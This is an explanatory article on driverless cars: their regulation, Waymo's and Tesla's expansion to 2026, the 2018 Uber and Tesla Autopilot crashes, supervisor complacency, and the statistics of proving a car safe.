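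Each limit removes some hazards. Streets are emptier at night, and clear weather helps the sensors. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 miles an hour needs about 4.7 times the distance of one at 30. The CPUC (2022) had already given Waymo wider limits for rides with a safety driver, a trained employee who can take over. Waymo could operate these rides at any hour and at up to 65 miles an hour in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, though not in heavy fog or rain.

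Mapping also limits where a car can go. A company that relies on detailed maps has to survey each street before offering rides there and update the map when the street changes. It can keep its cars out of unmapped districts, but fog may still form or a road crew may close a lane during a trip. SAE expects level 3 and 4 systems to detect when they are leaving their operating domain. Level 1 and 2 systems don't have to, and the driver may need to know where the system works.

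### From desert races to driverless taxis

DARPA held its first two driverless car races, in 2004 and 2005, in the desert, with no city traffic. The third competition, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a closed air base in California, where the cars had to obey traffic rules and deal with one another and with cars driven by people. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course.

Google hired engineers from the leading teams and started its own project in 2009, which became Waymo in 2016. For years its cars drove on public roads with safety drivers. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that, by Waymo's account, its first 10 million miles took ten years and the next 10 million took one.

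Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015 through a software update to cars its customers already owned. Autopilot could steer within a lane and adjust the car's speed, but the driver had to supervise it, which made it a level 2 system. This approach put the technology on many roads quickly, in cars that customers paid for, but it relied on owners to supervise the system without the training that test drivers receive, and several fatal crashes followed.

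Driverless service was slower and more expensive to expand. The operator had to buy the cars, map the streets and pay for remote staff before collecting any fares. But it could inspect every car, choose which streets to serve and withdraw the whole fleet if something went wrong. Waymo opened its public service in 2020 in Phoenix suburbs with wide streets and little rain.

Cruise chose the denser streets of San Francisco and in June 2022 won permission to charge for driverless rides. Its cars could not yet pull up to the kerb, so they stopped in traffic lanes to let passengers in and out. Regulators approved the service despite concerns about these stops, according to Fortune's *Cruise taxis can now charge passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco* (2022). The company withdrew its driverless taxis after a serious crash in October 2023 and never reopened the service.

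### Permission to drive

US carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but in this period did not cover how well software drove. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, could investigate defects and order recalls, but only after the cars were on sale. The Department of Transportation used SAE's levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, as Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* notes, but the policy was guidance and did not require approval before sale. Tesla could therefore release Autopilot to its customers without proving to a regulator that it was safe.

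States decided who could test cars without a driver. Arizona had no permit system like California's. Its governor ordered state agencies to support testing in 2015. In March 2018, another governor's order let companies run cars with nobody inside if they first stated in writing that the cars could obey traffic laws and stop safely after a failure.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required a permit to test self-driving cars, even with a safety driver. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in test cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the rules did not apply because an employee supervised each car, as a Tesla owner would. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

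California then approved rules for driverless testing in February 2018 and began approving applications that April, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*. Waymo, which had tested in the state with safety drivers since 2014, received its driverless testing permit in October 2018 (The Robot Report, 2021).

A company then needed a deployment permit to offer a commercial service outside a testing programme. The California DMV (2021) issued these permits to Cruise and Waymo in September 2021, but the companies also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. Cruise waited eight months for the CPUC to approve paid driverless rides.

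New rules adopted in April 2026 kept the stages and added conditions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 50,000 miles of testing for a light vehicle in each phase, first with a safety driver and then without one. That requirement is low, since ten cars driving 100 miles a day would complete a phase in 50 days. The rules also require a safety case and let the DMV restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive, and how many it can operate. Emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the companies must direct the cars to leave within two minutes.

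### How far driverless service had spread by late 2026

In 2026, Waymo served 15 markets and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that by the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and were adding about 50 million every three months. They still account for less than one in every 10,000 miles that Americans drive.

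Waymo has continued to expand its service areas, adding nearly 250 square miles across five of them within a week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Tesla also confined its cars to mapped-out service areas once it started removing the supervisor. It began taxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen supervised cars. Kothari cites a partly crowd-sourced count that puts the fleet at more than 1,300 by December 2026. Tesla claims its taxis have driven 10 million autonomous miles, but has not made clear whether this includes supervised driving. Its San Francisco taxis still had supervisors in November, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla has also invited some customers to buy the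 Cybercab, which an owner could not take over because it has no steering wheel or pedals.

Freeways have been harder for Waymo to add. It began driverless freeway service in California in November 2025, paused it in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the problem during the pause, but three of its taxis later entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but its taxis continued to run on ordinary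 streets.

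## Why did human supervision of automated driving fail?

Human supervision failed because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely makes mistakes, and because companies relied on supervisors without making sure they were paying attention. Two people died as a result within five days in March 2018. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the employee supervising it was streaming a television show. In Mountain View, California, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a roadside barrier and killed its driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone.

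### The crash in Tempe

The car in Tempe was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, it was travelling at about 45 miles an hour (mph) on a dry road with street lighting. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead of it, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order companies to change, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table follows the timeline in the agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

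| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the left lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
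| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from one position, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to provide a second position, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would continue along that lane. It had detected her for more than four seconds without identifying that she was crossing the road.

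The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would have had to infer from her movement that she was crossing, because Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they saw them routinely.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to slow at more than 7 m/s² or its braking to build up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real, which also gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

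After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently. The operator received no warning when the delay began, and the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

### What earlier braking could have done

The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of how much the braking rules mattered. At 1.2 seconds, the car was moving at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, and had about 22 metres to go. If a car travelling at speed u slows at a constant rate a over a distance d, its final speed v is given by

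v² = u² − 2ad

To stop within 22 metres, the car had to decelerate at about 8.5 m/s². This was above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but below the roughly 9 m/s² that police found the car could reach on that road. The car recorded the first impact speed below, and the others are calculated from the NTSB's data.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
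| Up to 7 m/s², building up from zero at 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| The same, but counting the gentle slowing already under way for a turn | About 31 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up from zero at 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 or 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | The car stops just short of her |

The last two rows are best cases because they assume the brakes reach full force at once, which no real brake does. Removing the one-second delay alone would have lowered the impact speed by only 4 to 8 mph, because the braking would have built up too slowly. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking even when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, to 20 m/s³.

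Recognising her earlier would have helped much more. Uber reran the crash in a simulation with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The new software identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car from hitting her. Uber was testing its own software on a crash it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

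### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the Volvo's brake controller had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, and its braking system avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. In most cases, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear.

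Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber later resolved the conflict between the two systems by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo to let both operate together.

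Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, who recorded events on a tablet. This let the company run more cars, but the operator now had to look away from the road to touch the tablet.

The operator in Tempe had supervised the car on this route 73 times. According to the NTSB, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel more than 500 metres. She looked down again six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

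Uber banned phones in its test cars and told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel. A camera recorded each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

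The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and having no measures against automation complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors later charged the operator.

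The NTSB had good reason to blame the operator, who deliberately broke the rules by streaming a show at work. But ranking her distraction above Uber's decisions gives those decisions too little weight. Although Uber knew that some operators used their phones, it had removed the second operator, switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and programmed its own software to delay braking so that the remaining operator could act.

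### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla relied on the owners of its cars to supervise Autopilot. The first Autopilot death that the NTSB investigated happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes how a Tesla Model S hit a semitrailer that was crossing the road, with neither the car nor its driver braking. The driver had set the speed to 74 mph and had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, according to reports cited by EHS Today (2017).

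The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car driver for relying too much on automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design, which let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the system had given the driver "far too much leeway" (Fortune, 2019).

The Mountain View crash happened on 23 March 2018 on a freeway where an exit lane splits off to the left. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds. A Tesla Model X was following another car with its cruise speed set to 75 mph. At 5.9 seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left into the triangle of pavement between the exit lane and the main road. Two seconds later, it no longer detected a car ahead, so it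 began accelerating from 62 mph towards the set speed.

The Tesla hit the barrier at 71 mph. Its collision warning did not sound and its emergency brakes did not engage, because Tesla had not designed them to detect this kind of barrier. The driver did not brake or steer. Another car had damaged the crash cushion in front of the barrier 11 days earlier, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would probably have survived if the state had repaired it.

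The driver already knew about the steering fault. He had told relatives that it had happened several times in the same place, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, and investigators found that he had corrected it in time once before. Better information about Autopilot's limits would probably not have saved him. Having corrected the fault before may have made him more confident that he could do it again.

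Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring the turning force their hands applied to the steering wheel. This is a poor measure because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, or watch the road while holding the wheel too lightly to register. Some versions also allowed more than three minutes without hands on the wheel before giving a warning. Tesla shortened the delay after the crashes, but by 2020 it was still 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph, long enough at the higher speed to travel a quarter of a mile. European rules required a visual warning within 15 seconds.

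Even the European limit is long compared with a typical crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed crash events in 2017 and found that in most of them, drivers had less than three seconds to notice the danger and react. In Mountain View, the whole sequence from the steering error to the impact took less than six seconds. A delayed warning can encourage a driver to resume watching, but it may not arrive before a crash.

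Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot was for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, but the software let drivers turn it on wherever it could detect lane markings. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied with the steps they were taking. Tesla did not formally respond, but later told investigators that such limits did not apply to driver assistance because the driver decided where its use was acceptable.

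A third fatal crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, closely resembled the one in Williston, nearly three years after the first death. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway that had more than 34 side roads and driveways within five miles. The NTSB again cited the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, but this time also cited Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use Autopilot.

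Inattention was also a factor in a less serious crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018. The car ahead of a Tesla changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine, and the Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. The NTSB found that the driver had relied too much on Autopilot, whose design had let him disengage from driving.

The four crashes show that some Autopilot drivers stopped paying attention despite written warnings. The Model X manual had more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, and the car reminded drivers to keep their hands on the wheel every time they turned Autopilot on. Four crashes are not enough to estimate how often drivers stop paying attention, since investigators choose serious or unusual cases.

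NHTSA had set no standard for monitoring drivers. In its Mountain View report, the NTSB called NHTSA's approach to automated cars misguided because the agency waited for problems to occur. The NTSB also said NHTSA's defects office had not thoroughly investigated how drivers were misusing Autopilot. It recommended that NHTSA assess whether Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk, help write standards for driver monitoring, and then make them compulsory.

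### Why people stop watching

Psychologists had described this problem long before there were self-driving cars. Lisanne Bainbridge studied people who supervised automated industrial plants, and her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes several paradoxes. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but then ask a person to monitor the machine and handle whatever they could not automate, which is therefore often the hardest part of the job.

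Automation also makes people worse at this remaining work. To take over in an emergency, an operator needs the skill to control the process by hand and an understanding of what it is doing, and operators who seldom control it by hand lose both. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour.

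Experiments support the idea that reliability itself causes inattention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to perform two flight simulation tasks by hand while also watching for engine faults that an automatic monitoring system missed. The volunteers caught far fewer of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of the missed faults.

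That last result suggests that competing tasks are a large part of the problem, though volunteers in a short experiment know they are being tested. A driver on a familiar commute expects nothing to happen and has a phone within reach. The NTSB also cites evidence of complacency among air traffic controllers and pilots and in the grounding of a passenger ship.

Improving a machine can increase the overall risk if its human supervisor becomes complacent. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles, and an alert supervisor misses 1 per cent of these errors. One error then goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If engineers improve the car so that it makes an error only once every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor relaxes and misses 20 per cent, one error goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles. The risk has doubled, although the car makes a tenth as many errors. These numbers are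 invented, and the result depends on how much the supervisor's attention declines. In this example, the improved car is safer overall only if the supervisor misses fewer than 10 per cent of its errors.

Uber's operators had little reason to expect a serious failure. The company's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Since September 2016, they had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. An operator could look at a phone for several seconds, see that nothing had happened and conclude that doing so was safe.

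### Keeping the supervisor attentive

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly than a sensor in the steering wheel. By 2018, Cadillac was selling a car with an infrared camera that followed the driver's head position. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when an operator looked away for several seconds. The Tempe operator had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, seven times for at least three seconds, so such a camera would probably have detected her inattention well before the pedestrian appeared.

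The timing and type of alert matter too. The NTSB cites a NHTSA study in which drivers were more attentive when the system prompted them after two seconds of inattention instead of seven. Alerts that combined a light with a sound or vibration also worked better than single alerts at getting drivers to take control after an unexpected lane change. But a camera can only check where a driver is looking, so it may not detect a driver who is facing the road but thinking about something else, which can also impair driving.

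Uber restored the second operator when it resumed testing in December 2018. If two operators each looked away 34 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away only about 12 per cent of the time. In practice, their lapses may coincide, because they see the same uneventful road, may distract each other with conversation, and may each assume that the other is watching. On the other hand, a colleague in the next seat makes it harder to stream a television show. The NTSB said that the second operator and the new cameras began to address the problem. Two operators are practical for a test fleet, but not for privately owned cars.

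The more radical remedy is to build a car that does not need a supervisor. In 2013, Google tested a freeway system with its own employees. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that videos had shown employees using phones, putting on make-up and falling asleep. The company dropped the feature and concentrated on cars that could do all the driving themselves.

Removing the human supervisor eliminates complacency but makes the software responsible for every hazard a driver would otherwise catch. The software must also balance missed hazards against false alarms without handing difficult cases to a person. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Those tests do not show whether the change would work at 45 mph on busier roads.

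### The makers' reply

Tesla has argued that supervised automation prevents more crashes than it causes, and has published figures showing fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than off. The argument has some merit, because people also get distracted when they drive without automation. According to a national survey cited by the NTSB, about 9.7 per cent of US drivers were using a phone at a typical daylight moment in 2018. A driver who is going to look at a phone anyway may well be safer in a car that keeps to its lane and brakes for traffic.

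But the published rates compare different kinds of driving, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose there are 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 1 per million on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90 per cent of Autopilot miles and 30 per cent of manual miles are on highways, the overall rates will be 0.28 with Autopilot and 0.76 without it. Autopilot will appear to cut crashes by almost two-thirds even though it prevents none. Figures like Tesla's could also hide a real benefit or harm, and they do not show whether Autopilot makes drivers look away more often.

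The case is stronger for systems that leave the driving to a person and intervene only when a crash is imminent, as the Volvo's emergency brakes did. The person has to keep steering and so has a reason to watch the road, while the machine does the monitoring, which it can do for hours without lapses. But such a system protects people only from hazards it can detect, and the Tesla's emergency brakes could not detect the barrier in Mountain View.

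## How can anyone show that a self-driving car is safe?

Test driving alone can't show that a self-driving car is safe before it goes on sale or into service. Deaths are so rare per mile that a test fleet would need years or decades to produce enough evidence. Companies therefore rely on simulation, track tests and written safety arguments before launch, and on crash statistics afterwards. Waymo has now driven enough miles to show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar city streets, but not enough to show the same for deaths. Federal agencies are also investigating why its cars kept passing stopped school buses.

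### Counting miles without a failure

Suppose a car has a chance r of failing in any one mile. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

A tester wants n to be large enough that a dangerous car would be unlikely to finish with a clean record. Setting the chance at 5 per cent gives

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails less than once in 1,000 miles, for example, takes about 3,000 miles of driving without a failure. The 95 per cent means that a car with a higher failure rate would pass this test at most 5 per cent of the time.

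Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to road deaths. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

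The formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same and that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later.

### When cars crash, improve or change

The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths, and even a very safe fleet will eventually be involved in one. One death raises the number of miles needed to show that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, though it does not prove that the fleet is worse. With one death, the condition becomes e^(−rn)(1 + rn) = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 4.74/r. The table extends the calculation.

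| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Proving an improvement usually takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock used the formula

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the car's true rate. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The gap between the two rates is squared, so a small improvement is extremely hard to prove. A fleet that was 20 per cent safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles, and one that was 5 per cent safer would need 215 billion.

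Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock calculated.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
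| A rate 20 per cent lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These estimates use the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when there are only a few crashes. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo for this. The problem matters most for a very safe fleet. For cars with a death rate 80 per cent below the human one, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

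The death rate from human driving also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer, so a self-driving fleet that matched human drivers in one decade could be worse than them in the next.

Software updates create a different problem, because the miles that one version has driven are evidence about that version. Strictly speaking, a company that changes the software after 100 million miles should start counting again. In practice, engineers assume that most of the old evidence still applies and test the parts they changed. This is reasonable for a small correction, but a change to how the software tracks objects can affect everything the planner does.

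### Tests that replace miles

Simulation lets engineers run dangerous situations thousands of times without risking anyone's life. Many simulators test the software on a list of scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Engineers can see whether the software handles each one, but to convert the results into a crash rate, they also need to know how often each scenario happens on real roads and which ones are missing from the list.

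*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that surrounds the car with ordinary traffic and lets dangerous situations develop. In about 6,000 runs, Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, crashed about four times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator gave the software the exact position of every object nearby, so the runs tested only its planning and could not have revealed a perception failure like the one in Tempe. The result also depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave, which engineers can check only against real traffic.

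Track tests, such as Thatcham's recreation of the Tempe crash with a dummy, use real sensors, brakes and tyres. They are slow and expensive, so testers can cover only a few situations, and a company that knows the tests in advance can tune its software to pass them.

For years, the public figure people most often used to compare companies was the number of disengagements, which are times when the safety driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. California required companies testing there to report disengagements every year, and journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

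This ranking is misleading because a company can improve its number without making its cars safer. It can test on easy roads or tell its safety drivers to intervene less often. An inattentive driver also produces fewer disengagements than a careful one, so Uber's operator in Tempe would have improved the company's score before the crash. Companies also differed in which disengagements they considered reportable. Disengagements are more useful to a company's own engineers, who can replay each one in simulation to find out whether the car would have crashed.

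### Driving rules and engineering standards

Another approach is to prove mathematically that a car's planned movements are safe. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the self-driving car and u is the speed of the car ahead. The self-driving car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. If d is negative, any gap is enough.

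Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If the self-driving car is sure to brake at 4 m/s² or more (b = 4 m/s²), it needs a gap of about 40 metres. If b is 6 m/s², it needs only 22 metres. A low value of b leaves gaps that other drivers will cut into, but if b is set too high, the proof no longer holds on a wet road, where the car may not be able to brake that hard.

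Other RSS rules cover cutting in, giving way, driving where the view is blocked, and avoiding a crash that someone else is about to cause. If every car followed the rules, none would hit another. On real roads, the proof shows only that the self-driving car will not cause a crash as long as it perceives its surroundings correctly and other road users stay within the assumed limits.

Engineering standards cover the rest of the design. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the three main standards. Koopman is a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami.

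ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error that makes the brakes fail. Engineers list the hazards and rate each one by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. Hazards with worse ratings need stricter safeguards. The third rating is hard to apply to a car with no driver.

ISO 21448 deals with cars that work as designed but are still dangerous. For example, a working camera may fail to detect a cyclist against a low sun, and Uber's programmers designed its software on the assumption that pedestrians would cross only at crosswalks. Under the standard, engineers search for conditions that trigger such problems until the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen doubt that engineers can always do this before launch, because there may be a huge number of very rare hazards. In that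 case, removing the hundred most common would leave much of the danger.

UL 4600, a standard written for self-driving vehicles, calls for a safety case that covers the total risk of the whole vehicle, including damage to property and the environment. It also calls for measurements on the road that would show whether the safety case was wrong. The standard contains long lists of things to consider, but the company writing the safety case has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as acceptably safe.

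### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. The cars had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96 per cent lower, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

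The results have changed little as the fleet has grown. Waymo (2026) reported in June that, across 220 million miles, its cars had been in 94 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's safety page now covers 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes in which | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
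|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone reported an injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Someone died or was seriously injured | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company's fleet usually supplies only one of the cars in a crash, so comparing its crash rate with the human rate of one per 200 miles would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

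The researchers then adjust for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20 per cent of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, its rate should be compared with the human average for that mix, which is 4.8. If Waymo's rate is 1, the reduction is 79 per cent with the adjustment and 64 per cent without it.

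Finally, they correct for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 per cent of the total. This raises the human rate by almost half. Without the correction, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The other two rows in the table lack this correction, so they probably understate Waymo's advantage.

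The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that federal rules require it to file. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was properly parked, because police records don't count such vehicles either. It therefore can't measure harm that a Waymo car causes without contact, such as by making another driver swerve.

Waymo's cars have improved least on rear-end crashes. Injury crashes of this type fell by 48 per cent and now make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. The Waymo car is probably the one being hit in most of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that uses federal reports from all self-driving companies, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. This ratio does not establish who was at fault, because a car that brakes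 unexpectedly can contribute to being hit from behind.

### How strong is the evidence?

Critics quoted by Quartz want more independent studies, since Waymo or its partners produced much of the evidence. Waymo replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Outsiders have done similar work. Jang, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police. But outsiders still have to rely on Waymo for the number of miles its cars have driven.

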